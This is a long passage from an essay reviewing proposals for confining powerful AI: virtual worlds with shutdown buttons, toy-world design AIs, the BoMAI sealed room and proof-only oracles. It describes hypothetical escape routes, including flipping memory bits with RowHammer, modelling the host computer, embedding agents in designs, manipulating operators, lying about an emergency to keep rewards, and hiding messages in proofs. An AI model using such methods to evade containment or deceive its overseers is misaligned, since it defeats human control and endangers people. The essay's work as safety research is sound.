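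Whether the AI would go further and cause interference depends on what it believes its actions can do. Looking for evidence doesn't raise its suspicion on average, since a test that is equally likely to move it from 20 per cent to 30 or to 10 leaves the average at 20. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable when the answer depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. Learning whether the virtual machine is reliable would meet that description if its reliability were a fixed fact.

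But the reliability of a real machine may depend on what the AI does. Heavy calculation can strain the hardware and flip bits, and the RowHammer attack is a way to flip them deliberately. Suppose the AI expects a score of 0.6 and can raise the probability of H2 from 1 per cent to 50 per cent by hammering its own memory. Ignoring the discount, its expected payoff rises from about 0.61 to 1.3. A related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, discussed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), shows that under six conditions an agent will reliably press or protect a shutdown button, depending on which outcome it prefers. One condition is that the agent is indifferent to having manipulated the button, and Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this condition. Armstrong's AI would meet it, because his formula has no term for how H2 came to be true.

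In *The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds*, Armstrong proposes letting the AI consider only random changes that its own actions do not cause. It may not consider the hypothesis that its actions cause changes, even though he says this is true. His stated reason is that an AI that suspected its actions were drawing a response might form a theory about the people outside and set a trap to test it. The ban also removes the motive to cause flips, since the AI cannot believe that it could.

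This is an awkward result for a proposal that began with an exactly true model. The ban is easy to impose on a planner that works from a fixed list of hypotheses, but much harder to impose on a system that forms its own, as the most capable systems do. In the proposal's favour, the AI has little time to notice a pattern, because a single unmistakable flip makes it certain of H2 and it then presses B. Armstrong also thinks people can test the choice of hypothesis before putting a powerful AI in the virtual world. They could test a weak AI by flipping bits and seeing whether it stops, but that would not tell them whether a stronger one would form the forbidden hypothesis.

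### Which leaks it can notice

The AI is also better at noticing some faults than others. Armstrong compares two versions of H2, one with a single unknown flip rate for the whole world and another in which each bit has its own. Suppose the AI checks ten memory cells ten times each, and one cell looks wrong every time while the other nine never do. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, this pattern is about 67,000 times as probable under the second version as under the first. An AI using the second version would therefore suspect a fault in one small part of the hardware much sooner. Armstrong concludes that H2 should include almost every structured process that could flip bits at random.

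Even with the right hypothesis, the AI can only check samples of its virtual machine. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent inside its environment has to rely on a model that fits within that environment. The AI can know every rule of the machine, but it can't predict every bit in advance, because that would take a second machine of the same size inside the first. A flip could also hit the part of the AI that calculates the probability of H2.

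The button does not protect against leaks that leave the virtual bits unchanged. The computer can give off radio signals or corrupt a neighbouring program's memory while the virtual machine runs exactly to specification. H1 is then true, and the AI is right to believe it. The button therefore protects against some inward leaks but not outward ones.

One advantage of this blindness is that people can watch the machine. Reading its state does not change it, so watching neither triggers a shutdown nor affects the AI's payoff. Armstrong's *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, from later in June 2016, describes a design without this advantage. That AI cares only about events before a fixed time, when people switch it off and then read its output. If they look early, they may intervene early, which gives the AI a reason to influence them. Armstrong adds that if the AI gives even slight weight to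 later events, it may put a manipulative trick in its output whenever doing so doesn't interfere with its main goal.

False alarms would be common in a large simulation, since chips sometimes corrupt data silently and the AI cannot tell an error caused by a stray particle from one caused by an intruder. Each alarm requires only a restart, but people who restart the machine every week will probably stop investigating why. Conitzer (2026) raises a similar worry in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* about an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. The safeguard would be pointless if the AI succeeded and people simply turned it back on and made shutdown harder to reach.

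Armstrong's AI takes on much the same goal once it is sure of H2. Conitzer warns that such an AI might delay, rearrange the world to make its shutdown more certain, or create other AIs to confirm that the shutdown had worked. The discount gives Armstrong's AI a reason not to delay if the button works. But the button is part of the machine that has just malfunctioned. If a flip disables the button, all of the AI's remaining payoff depends on getting it pressed, and the formula doesn't limit how the AI does this. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, worry less about AIs that misbehave to get themselves switched off. They argue that people can let such an AI shut down, adjust its environment and try again. That seems reasonable when the misbehaviour is a batch of disturbing pictures, which is their example, but less so when the AI has just found a fault in its container.

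### When the machine is right and the science is wrong

H2 concerns the virtual machine, not whether the simulation matches nature. If the simulated chemistry is wrong but the computer runs it correctly, H1 is true and the error never leads the AI to press B. People have to find such errors themselves.

Armstrong proposes finding models by testing them to destruction. When the AI returns an absurd-looking solution, such as setting interest rates to −1 per cent, people have to work out whether it is a brilliant idea or the result of a flaw in the model. The example is apt because several central banks already had negative rates when he wrote.

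His list of candidate drugs resembles what chemists already get from docking programs, which calculate how well each molecule in a library would fit a site on a protein. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search found more potent molecules, and the share of molecules that worked in the laboratory rose as their calculated scores improved. The comparison is weak because chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search. Still, the rising success rate is some evidence that searching an imperfect model harder finds more real drugs rather than mainly the model's mistakes.

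Search has become a bottleneck. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) say in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* that libraries now hold trillions of molecules, while full docking becomes difficult beyond a few billion. Their method docks a sample, selects a varied set of high-scoring molecules and looks for similar ones. In tests on eight proteins, it recovered over 75 per cent of the high-scoring molecules while docking less than 5 per cent of the library. Better search is therefore useful here, but ordinary software already provides much of it.

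A list of molecules that might bind is unlikely to hide a catastrophe, since chemists test each one separately. Armstrong thinks the danger grows as the virtual world becomes richer and closer to the real one, and his example of a flu cure that causes delayed deaths comes from a rich model. That model connects a description of cells to a description of epidemics through bridging laws, such as a rule that a person whose cells collapse counts as dead. Designers can then check whether the AI's cure works by killing people. The check only works if someone has thought of death and the simulation runs long enough to reach it, and it would still pass a cure that left everyone sterile.

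## Copying designs from an AI that optimises a toy world

In a forum post of 31 July 2018, Alex Mennen proposed letting an AI produce designs whose parts have to work together, such as a bridge or an engine, in a toy world with fully specified, simplified physics and a stock of materials. People would watch what the AI builds there and build a copy in reality. Such designs are harder to get by having an AI list candidates to test one at a time, as chemists can do with drug molecules. Like Armstrong's sealed room, the proposal relies on the AI's indifference to the real world. Readers mostly questioned whether an AI capable enough to be useful would stay indifferent.

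### Two descriptions of the same program

Suppose people ask the AI to build a bridge in the toy world that carries a certain load. One way to describe the AI is as a physical program trying to get the right bits into the computer memory that represents the bridge. If it is clever enough, it might break into other computers to get more processing power, or persuade an operator to change the memory by hand.

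On the other description, the AI is an abstract computation trying to get a result in another abstract computation, the toy world. Its goal is then about the model, like that of the chess program that searches for checkmate. An AI that seized every computer on Earth could change what the screens show about the toy bridge, but not whether the plan works in the toy world. Mennen thinks AIs that fit this second description are generally safer, and that steering development towards them could delay the arrival of dangerous ones.

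A forum post called *Platonism* draws the same distinction, which matters most when the problem is too hard for the AI to solve. If the AI aims to have a proof stored in a physical computer's memory and cannot find one, it has a reason to acquire resources and power, whereas an AI that aims to output the proof "in isolation from any world" can only do its best with what it has. The post defines the right kind of goal but does not explain how to train an AI to have it.

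One reader asked Mennen why the abstract kind of AI wouldn't want a faster computer. Extra processors wouldn't change the toy world, but they would let the AI compare more bridges and find a better one. Mennen replied that the AI is part of the abstraction too. People simulate a small mathematical world that contains both the river and an AI running on idealised hardware of fixed speed, and they observe the result. Tricking these people into adding processors would speed up the physical machine, but the mathematical world contains no people to trick and no processors to add. The AI in that world would only waste time by composing the trick, so an accurate simulation of it would leave the trick out as well.

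The reader found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences, though a second explanation helped. A chess program may make it easier to accept. The program "prefers" checkmate, but its code already determines what it outputs after searching a million positions, and a machine that let it search two million would be running a different computation. Mennen's argument is sound for such a program, as long as the simulation is accurate.

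### Building the bridge and correcting the physics

Engineers would build a real copy of the bridge from the toy world and see whether it works. Suppose the toy physics includes gravity and the strength of steel but no wind. The AI designs a very light bridge, and the real copy sways too much in the wind to be usable. The engineers trace the failure to the missing wind, add wind to the toy world and run the AI again.

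The reader who had asked about processors also doubted that anyone could build a virtual world close enough to reality for solutions to carry over. Mennen accepted that this might limit the method, but replied that lots of engineering tasks need no more physics than people can already write down. That seems right for bridges, which engineers already design using simulations. The reader then objected that human designers respect many constraints they could not easily list, and that better physics would not supply these. For example, designers assume that painters must be able to reach every part of a bridge and that the parts must fit on a lorry. Such constraints also narrow the search, so an AI without them has more designs to consider and more ways to go wrong.

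A more serious limit, which Mennen acknowledged, is that such an AI could not help people work out how to stop others from building dangerous AI, because that requires reasoning about the real world. A careful developer might get excellent bridge designs from it, but these would not stop a careless developer from building an AI that could plan against governments.

### A bridge with an agent in it

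The design might also contain an agent, which Mennen thought could be catastrophic. Once the toy world has wind, the AI might return a bridge with motorised weights that counteract the swaying and a program that controls them. The program would be harmless if it followed a fixed formula, but the AI might instead design an agent that works out what sort of world it is in and then decides what to do. This agent keeps the bridge steady in the toy world, where it finds a river, wind and steel, but the copy on the real bridge may manipulate the people and break into the computers it finds there.

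More testing in the toy world would not reveal the problem, because the agent has nothing to do there except behave well. It need not be hiding anything. The first AI's indifference to the real world does not help either. That AI optimises only for a steady bridge in the toy world, where an agent that would explore the internet scores exactly as well as one that would not.

Repeated correction could make such agents more likely. Engineers whose copies keep failing may ask for a bridge that works under many versions of the toy physics, as Armstrong suggested asking for one treatment that works on many cancers. An obvious way to design such a bridge is to include a controller that measures its surroundings and adapts to them.

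Mennen suggested designing the AI so that it never produces agents, or finding a reliable way to detect and reject designs that contain them. Both require a definition of an agent that settles borderline cases, such as a program that learns how a bridge moves. Another option is to let the AI create only agents that direct their efforts at the toy world and build only agents with the same restriction. A bridge controller restricted in this way could still be useful on a real bridge, since it would respond to each gust as though it were happening in the toy world.

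A commenter objected that this restriction needed a recipe, or at least a proof that one exists, because otherwise people might as well just say "design it to be friendly". Mennen agreed. Achieving the restriction might be about as hard as building a general-purpose AI with the right goals, though Mennen's intuition was that it would be easier.

That intuition matters a lot because Mennen also wanted to use the method to design better AIs. People who had asked for an agent could not reject every design that contained one. They would have to formalise "optimises only over the toy world", give it to the AI as a design constraint, and inspect each successor before deciding whether to run it. Mennen called the result a possible route to a controlled intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a more capable one because people assigned it that task.

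### When the real world is the shorter hypothesis

The strongest reply to Mennen's post was that an AI might be unable to keep to the abstract description. Even a toy world with simple rules may be far too complicated to optimise directly, because the number of possible bridges is astronomical. A capable AI would therefore run simulations of the toy world and look for simplified models that make the search manageable. It might then come across a model of the physical world in which the toy world is running on a computer.

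This model is false as a claim about the abstract toy world, but the AI tests its models against the simulator, which is a real machine. Suppose the model predicts that a certain pattern of memory accesses will strengthen the bridge by flipping a bit in its representation. This doesn't follow from the rules of the toy world, but when the AI tries the pattern, the bit flips and the simulator shows a stronger bridge. The false model has passed its test, and an AI that judges plans by the simulator's output now has a reason to learn about computers.

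The commenter proposed that a toy world is safe if and only if its description is shorter than that of the physical world and the toy world together. The length of a world's description is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The idea comes from a standard way of weighing hypotheses, in which a hypothesis L bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

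A hypothesis that contains only the toy world can be longer than one that includes the real computer holding it, just as the text of a book can be much longer than directions to the book in a library. With invented numbers, suppose that the toy world's rules take 2,000 bits and that it also contains a million bits of arbitrary data, such as tables of materials and the layout of a building site, so that stating it directly takes 1,002,000 bits. If the laws of physics take 10,000 bits and directions to the computer take another 50,000, the hypothesis that includes the real computer is only 60,000 bits long. It therefore starts with 2⁹⁴²⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the hypothesis that contains only the toy world.

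This depends on the directions being short. If the million bits came from coin tosses, the results couldn't be worked out from the laws of physics alone, and the directions would need about a million bits to specify them. The physical hypothesis gains only when the data look arbitrary from inside the toy world but follow from something outside it, as tables of the strength of steel do. Yet the AI could also explain those tables with a hypothesis that uses the real laws of physics to fill them in and mentions no computer, which might be shorter still. So a large amount of data doesn't by itself make a toy world dangerous. The most dangerous toy world is probably one full of traces of its makers, such as building regulations and a catalogue of spare parts.

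Meeting the condition is no guarantee either, because it describes only the weights that the AI starts with. Without the extra data, the same toy world has a description 58,000 bits shorter than the physical one. Suppose the simulator makes an error about once in every trillion (2⁴⁰) bits it processes. A hypothesis that treats these errors as random loses about 40 bits each time one occurs, while a physical hypothesis that predicts them exactly loses almost nothing. The physical hypothesis catches up after about 1,450 errors. An AI that had found a way to cause errors could produce that many quickly.

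### Fixing the hypotheses in advance

Designers could respond by giving the AI a fixed ontology, a built-in list of the things that exist, so that it never searches through all hypotheses weighted by length. If the list contains only the toy world, the physical hypothesis starts with a weight of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The commenter answered that no strong AI could work this way with a feasible amount of computing power. Optimising directly over the fixed ontology is intractable, and the commenter thinks the search through possible hypotheses is what makes intelligence powerful.

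Chess supports part of this answer. The rules fit on a page, but no program can play well by following every line to the end, so strong programs use learned estimates of which positions are good. These estimates are simplified models of chess, which the programs find by search. But a network that takes in a chess position and puts out a number has little capacity to represent anything outside the game, such as its own power supply. Designers can apparently let a system search for better approximations without letting it search for models of other worlds, at least when they restrict the approximations to a narrow enough form. The commenter's answer is more convincing for a system that can write and test arbitrary programs, and designing a complicated machine may well require such a system.

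Readers had raised a subtler problem years earlier, about a similar proposal set in Conway's Game of Life. Physicists use quantities that nobody observes directly, and an AI might do the same. It could be certain that nothing exists beyond the grid and still adopt equations that happen to describe a computer, because they improve its predictions. Its plans could then affect the real world even though it regarded the equations as a mathematical convenience. Giving the outside world a weight of zero stops the AI from believing that world exists, but not from using equations that describe it.

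### Leaks that come back

Another reader expected the hardware to undermine the proposal however good the theory was. In theory, quantum cryptography is perfectly secure because it sends single particles, which an eavesdropper cannot intercept unnoticed. But the first real systems sometimes sent several particles at once, and an attacker could intercept the extra ones without being detected. The reader expected a toy world to have similar flaws, perhaps unnoticed ones.

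Mennen asked whether the reader was worried about leaks out of the simulation or into it. Outward leaks are certain, but Mennen considered them tolerable as long as the AI has no incentive to exploit them. Inward leaks worried Mennen more, because the proposal is meant to keep the real world from influencing the abstract one. Mennen thought engineers could probably make hardware as reliable as they liked with enough error detection and correction, but claimed no expertise. An evolved circuit that became a radio partly inspired the post, because it picked up signals that a simulated test would not have contained.

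The most dangerous leaks seem to be those in which the AI's computation affects the hardware and the hardware then changes the simulation. The AI learns nothing from a processor's heat if the heat never changes the simulation, and a stray particle that flips a bit is only noise if the AI can't influence it. With RowHammer, a program can change its own data, so an AI could learn which memory accesses give the result it wants. Error correction stops this feedback even if it does nothing about the heat.

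One simple method is to run every step on two computers and halt if the results disagree. If each computer makes an error in one step in a billion, and the errors are independent, both fail at the same step about once in a billion billion steps, and the error goes unnoticed only if they fail in the same way. Because the hardware triggers the halt, this method avoids the delicate payoffs that Armstrong needed to make his AI shut itself down. However, a bug in the simulator's code would affect both machines identically, so it would never trigger the halt, and it would be completely predictable.

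The engineers create a slower feedback loop when they build a design, see how it fails and change the toy physics, because the AI's output in one run then affects its world in the next. Resetting the AI between runs should prevent it from exploiting this loop. But each correction also adds data about the real world to the toy one, so as the designs improve, the toy world gets closer to violating the condition on description length.

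### A proof about a real sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a related result for an AI confined to a physical room. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

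BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then all the rewards it is maximising are fixed, so power over the outside world would be useless to it. Unlike the AI in a toy world, BoMAI may know a great deal about the outside world. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that this world exists without ever observing it directly.

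The agent has to learn what determines its rewards, and it could get this wrong. Suppose one of its world-models equates the reward with the number the operator types, and another equates it with the number stored in a certain memory cell. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the cell, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which is right. But an agent using the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world. It might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting some process that eventually changes the cell to the maximum reward.

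### The memory that an outside world takes up

To exclude models of the second kind, Cohen and colleagues made memory expensive. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape. During an episode it can use only a tape of ℓ cells, and its starting weight contains the factor

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

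A model in which the outside world stands still during an episode can compute all outside events later, when the unlimited tape is available. A model in which the reward depends on the outside effects of the agent's actions must compute those effects before it produces the reward, so it needs space for them on the short tape. If that took 20 extra cells, for example, β = 0.5 would cut the model's weight by a factor of about a million, and β = 0.1 would cut it by a factor of 10²⁰.

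They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode helped to cause. Writing ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ for the model with the greatest weight at the start of episode i, which is the one BoMAI plans with, their theorem is

lim(β→0) P(there is an i₀ such that ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign for every i > i₀) = 1

A severe enough penalty on memory makes it arbitrarily likely that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI will plan only with benign models.

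The proof combines two results and an assumption. After enough episodes, the leading model predicts almost perfectly what happens under the agent's own behaviour. With a small enough β, it also eventually uses no more memory than μ, a perfectly accurate model of the real environment. The probability of this approaches 1 as β shrinks. The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than μ. A leading model that stayed non-benign would therefore have to use both more memory than μ and no more than μ, which is impossible.

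Without the assumption, the memory-cell problem returns. A dangerous model might save a few cells by simplifying the furniture and use them for a crude rule about what happens when the operator follows certain instructions. The rule could be badly wrong without having made the model's predictions any worse, because BoMAI may never have tried those instructions. The penalty on memory would then fail to exclude the model, or even favour it. As evidence for the assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This shows that larger systems tend to take more memory to handle, which is plausible anyway, but it is little evidence about whether a small, crude rule about the outside could escape the penalty.

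An earlier version of the theorem, which Cohen presented in the 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, used description length. Cohen offered prizes for good comments, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about hypotheses in which simulated aliens accurately predict the agent's observations. Such a hypothesis can have a short description even though it contains a whole civilisation. After a different objection from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Cohen replaced description length with the number of states in the Turing machine. The 2020 version used memory instead.

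The theorem would not carry over to Mennen's toy world, even though a penalty on memory looks like a good answer to the commenter's worry. Physical laws plus directions to a computer may be short to write down, but running that hypothesis in full takes far more memory than running the toy world alone, because it must simulate the computer and its surroundings. The theorem, however, compares every model with a perfectly accurate one, which is benign in the sealed room because the walls hold. If a toy world runs on leaky hardware, the perfectly accurate model of what the simulator does includes the hardware. A model of the toy world alone is less accurate, and enough evidence will overcome any fixed penalty. The penalty for modelling the hardware may also be small, since a rule such as "this bit flips when its neighbours are busy" takes very little memory.

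### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not specify when episode i₀ occurs or limit what BoMAI might do before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this need not be a worry, because the agent should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, since a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in many early episodes and could repeatedly show it what happens when the door opens.

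Christiano argued in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that a result of this type didn't need the special treatment of memory. Whenever the agent acts on a false belief about a memory cell, the false model makes a wrong prediction and loses weight. After a limited number of failures the agent abandons that model, so it would eventually stop anyway. Cohen replied that he wanted an agent that became safe without first trying the dangerous plans. Christiano thought this aim was reasonable but stronger than anything the theorem established, and that other things similar to memory could cause the same problem. He seems to be right that the theorem falls short of Cohen's aim, because a guarantee that holds only in the limit allows any finite number of disasters, and even one may be too many.

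BoMAI is also impossible to build as described. The theorems require the true environment to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world, along with many others. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, which plays games such as chess by exhaustive search. Minimax was impractical, but it came before programs that play well.

In exchange for these assumptions, BoMAI could work on real problems. Its operator can give it real medical data and ask for a research proposal, without using a toy world. A separate theorem shows that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better. But it earns reward for convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only where the operator could detect an error. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether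 they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would earn more by saying no, because an operator who believed the truth would leave the room and end its rewards.

Cohen and colleagues think this kind of deception is safe enough to correct by trial and error. When a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go in to judge the next one, then ask BoMAI in a new episode for the best argument against it. That works for a research proposal that people can examine at leisure, but less well for urgent decisions, such as how to treat a patient with appendicitis. In the forum discussion, Cohen suggested that on tasks a program can check, the program could replace the operator and give the reward.

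## An AI that may output only checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules, and its result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. Some proposals would therefore let a powerful AI write proofs and nothing else. In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, Armstrong compares AIs in virtual worlds with proof-finding AIs of this kind.

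### A logic as a specified world

A logic closely resembles a fully specified simulated world. A state is the list of statements proved so far, and the starting state s₀ is the list of axioms. An action applies one of the permitted rules to statements on the list, and the transition function T adds the result. Suppose the axioms are "0 is even" and "if n is even, then n + 2 is even", and people ask for a proof that 4 is even. The AI adds "2 is even", then "4 is even", which completes the proof. A hard theorem may take millions of steps, but the AI never has to find out anything about nature.

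People set the goal, and they can get it wrong in the same way as in the simulated room. Someone who asks for the smallest factor of 91 and forgets to add "above 1" will get 1. This is an unintended solution, like the patient whose cancer is gone because he is dead. Correcting the goal and running the AI again is as easy as it is in the simulated room.

The main difference is that a theorem proved inside the box also holds outside it, while a simulated result may not. A drug that shrinks the simulated tumour may do nothing to a real one, because the simulated chemistry may be wrong. But if 91 = 7 × 13 follows from the rules of arithmetic inside the box, it follows from them outside too. The same problem arises only when a theorem is about a description of something physical, such as a proof that a plan is safe according to a model of the real world.

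### From the Moon to a single bit

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Yudkowsky and others, arrives at a proof-writing AI through an unfinished dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it will be safe only if its designers can give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to formalise. So Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware.

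Bob then says the AI can manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice won't tell it about humans, but Bob thinks the AI could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits. Bob objects that the AI can still choose when to send them, so she sets a fixed time.

Bob then asks what anyone could learn from a few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world past the danger from AI. The answer is a single bit, but the AI chooses it, and an AI with the wrong goal could choose whichever policy makes a hostile AI more likely later. Alice doubts that it could coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob says it could, meaning the kind of cooperation without contact that Armstrong illustrated with Clippy and Stapley.

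In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A proof checker reads the attempt and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

This question is better than the one about policies because the AI can no longer choose freely between the two answers. If the theorem has no proof, the AI cannot produce a 1. This assumes that the checker has no bugs, which is not always true. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* recounts how someone used a bug in the proof checker Lean to produce a false proof of the Collatz conjecture.

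The proof is withheld even after the checker finds it valid, because the AI could use it to send a message. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI chooses among them. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, gave the example of a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also encodes a terrible threat. Hiding a message would not be difficult. If a long proof contains 1,000 places where two steps could come in either order, the AI can encode 1,000 bits in their order, enough for about 125 characters of text.

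### Would such a machine be useful?

Bob then says the machine is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. She thinks the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but asks how this would save the world.

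Yudkowsky works on the mathematics of AI safety at MIRI, where he says researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true. When that has happened, it has lasted perhaps seven days. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so the machine would have put them ahead by a week or a month. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, for example about how to design an AI that can safely build successors. Bob answers that this would give the AI a rich output channel again, and that it could smuggle a trick into the design. Yudkowsky concludes that people should say concretely how they would use a restricted AI, because the uses they think of often turn out to be unsafe or not very useful.

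Much of the dispute is about what counts as useful. Bob counts a machine as useful only if it could end the danger from other people's AIs, a test that a cure for cancer would also fail. By any ordinary standard, Alice is right that the machine would be useful. Bob's evidence is one institute's experience, though it is plausible that researchers still looking for the right definitions would gain little from a machine that proves theorems.

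A better argument for Bob's side is that the single bit leaves out most of what mathematicians want. A reader of Christiano's post noted that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also brought massive progress on the much more general modularity conjecture. A 1 from Alice's machine would not have contributed anything to that progress.

### Getting out more than one bit

People can recover a whole answer by asking several questions. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) starts by extending the oracle from theorems to every problem in NP. This is a class of problems with yes-or-no answers, in which a fast program V can confirm every yes:

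the answer to x is yes ⇔ there is a certificate c with V(x, c) = 1

"Fast" means that V's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. If the question is whether a statement has a proof of a given length, the certificate is the proof and V is the proof checker. If the question is whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 46, the certificate could be 13, and V checks that 13 divides 91.

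People don't see the certificate, because the AI chose it, and learn only whether V accepted one. They can still use a series of these results to find the smallest factor of 91 above 1, halving the range it could lie in each time, starting with 2 to 91.

| Does 91 have a factor in this range? | Answer | Certificates the AI could give |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 46 | yes | 7 or 13 |
| 2 to 24 | yes | 7 or 13 |
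| 2 to 13 | yes | 7 or 13 |
| 2 to 7 | yes | 7 |
| 2 to 4 | no | none |
| 5 to 6 | no | none |

Christiano described a way to get a proof from an AI through yes-or-no questions. People ask whether the AI can find a proof 1 bit long, then 2 bits, and so on until it succeeds. They then ask whether it can find one of that length beginning with 0, and continue bit by bit until they have the whole proof. A comment on the provability oracle suggests the same method and adds that the oracle is essentially a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions.

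This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano also sketched a version that would recover a proof of length one trillion with about 80 questions. People first find the length by binary search, which takes about 40 questions. Then they add random conditions that each rule out half of all possible proofs. If N proofs exist, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy k conditions, and people use another 40 or so questions to find the k that leaves only one or two. If they take a little care to ensure that only one is left, they can let the AI send the entire proof, since no other message would get through.

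### Why "no" needs a proof too

In the table, the AI has to back up every yes, but it gives a no by producing nothing. People can't tell whether the factor doesn't exist, the AI failed to find it, or the AI is withholding it.

Suppose the AI withholds 7 when people ask about the range from 2 to 7. They conclude that the smallest factor lies between 8 and 13, rule out 8 to 10 and then 11 to 12, and end up with 13. If it withholds both factors at the first question, they end up with 91 and conclude that it is prime. The six questions therefore don't reduce the choice available to an AI that plans its refusals. It can steer people to 7, 13 or 91, the same numbers it could have chosen from if they had asked for a factor above 1. An AI can likewise steer people to a particular long proof by answering yes only when that proof fits the question.

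A "no" answer therefore needs evidence too. It is easy to show that 91 has no factor from 2 to 6, because dividing it by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 leaves remainders of 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1. Nobody could try every divisor of a thousand-digit number, but a complete factorisation would also be sufficient evidence. Since 91 = 7 × 13 and both 7 and 13 are prime, the only factors of 91 above 1 are 7, 13 and 91, none of which is from 2 to 6.

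Unlike factoring, many problems in NP have no known short certificate for a "no" answer, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. For example, it is hard to imagine a short demonstration that a theorem has no proof of fewer than a million symbols.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* therefore turns to interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has little computing power. If the verifier follows a fixed procedure, the exchange lets it check nothing beyond NP. Interaction helps much more if the verifier can toss coins that the prover cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her, and someone claims that they differ. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them back out and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who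 sees the colours can always tell, but a bluffer has to guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

A standard protocol uses random choices in a similar way to prove that a list of conditions has no solution. The verifier rewrites the conditions as a polynomial f(x₁, …, xₙ), which equals 1 when a combination of 0s and 1s satisfies them and 0 when it does not. If there is no solution, f adds up to 0 over all 2ⁿ combinations. The rest of the protocol goes as follows, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime p:

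1. The prover sends a polynomial g in x₁ alone, which it claims is the sum of f over all the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to show in the same way that f adds up to g(r) when x₁ = r.
3. After n rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier works out f for itself.

If a solution exists, the sum is not 0 and the prover has to send a false g. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false one matches the true one at a random r with probability at most d/p. Otherwise the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. The verifier can make p so large that the prover has almost no chance of passing all n rounds.

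The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how far such methods reach. Interactive proofs with a fast verifier and a reasonable number of messages (IP) can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). One such problem is finding which of a theorem's shortest proofs comes first in alphabetical order, because a computer can write out the candidates one at a time and erase each before starting the next. People can therefore demand that particular proof, just as they can demand the smallest prime factor of 91. If the AI must prove each no as well as each yes, it can give them only 7 or nothing, so it can no longer steer them to 13.

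For this to work, the verifier should release only the final result. If people could see where the AI stopped cooperating in a search of a million questions, the AI could send them about 20 bits by choosing where to stop.

The verifier has little work to do, but the prover may have a lot. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* leaves open how much extra computation the protocol takes. In the protocol above, a prover without a shortcut has to add up 2ⁿ terms, which is about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Christiano had doubted for a similar reason that anyone could demand the shortest possible proof. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but not that they could show their proof was the shortest. His own scheme asks only for the shortest proof that the AI can find, which is far more practical but provides no evidence when the answer is no. For hard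 theorems, there seems to be no way at present to get an answer that the AI can feasibly compute but didn't choose.

### What people could ask for

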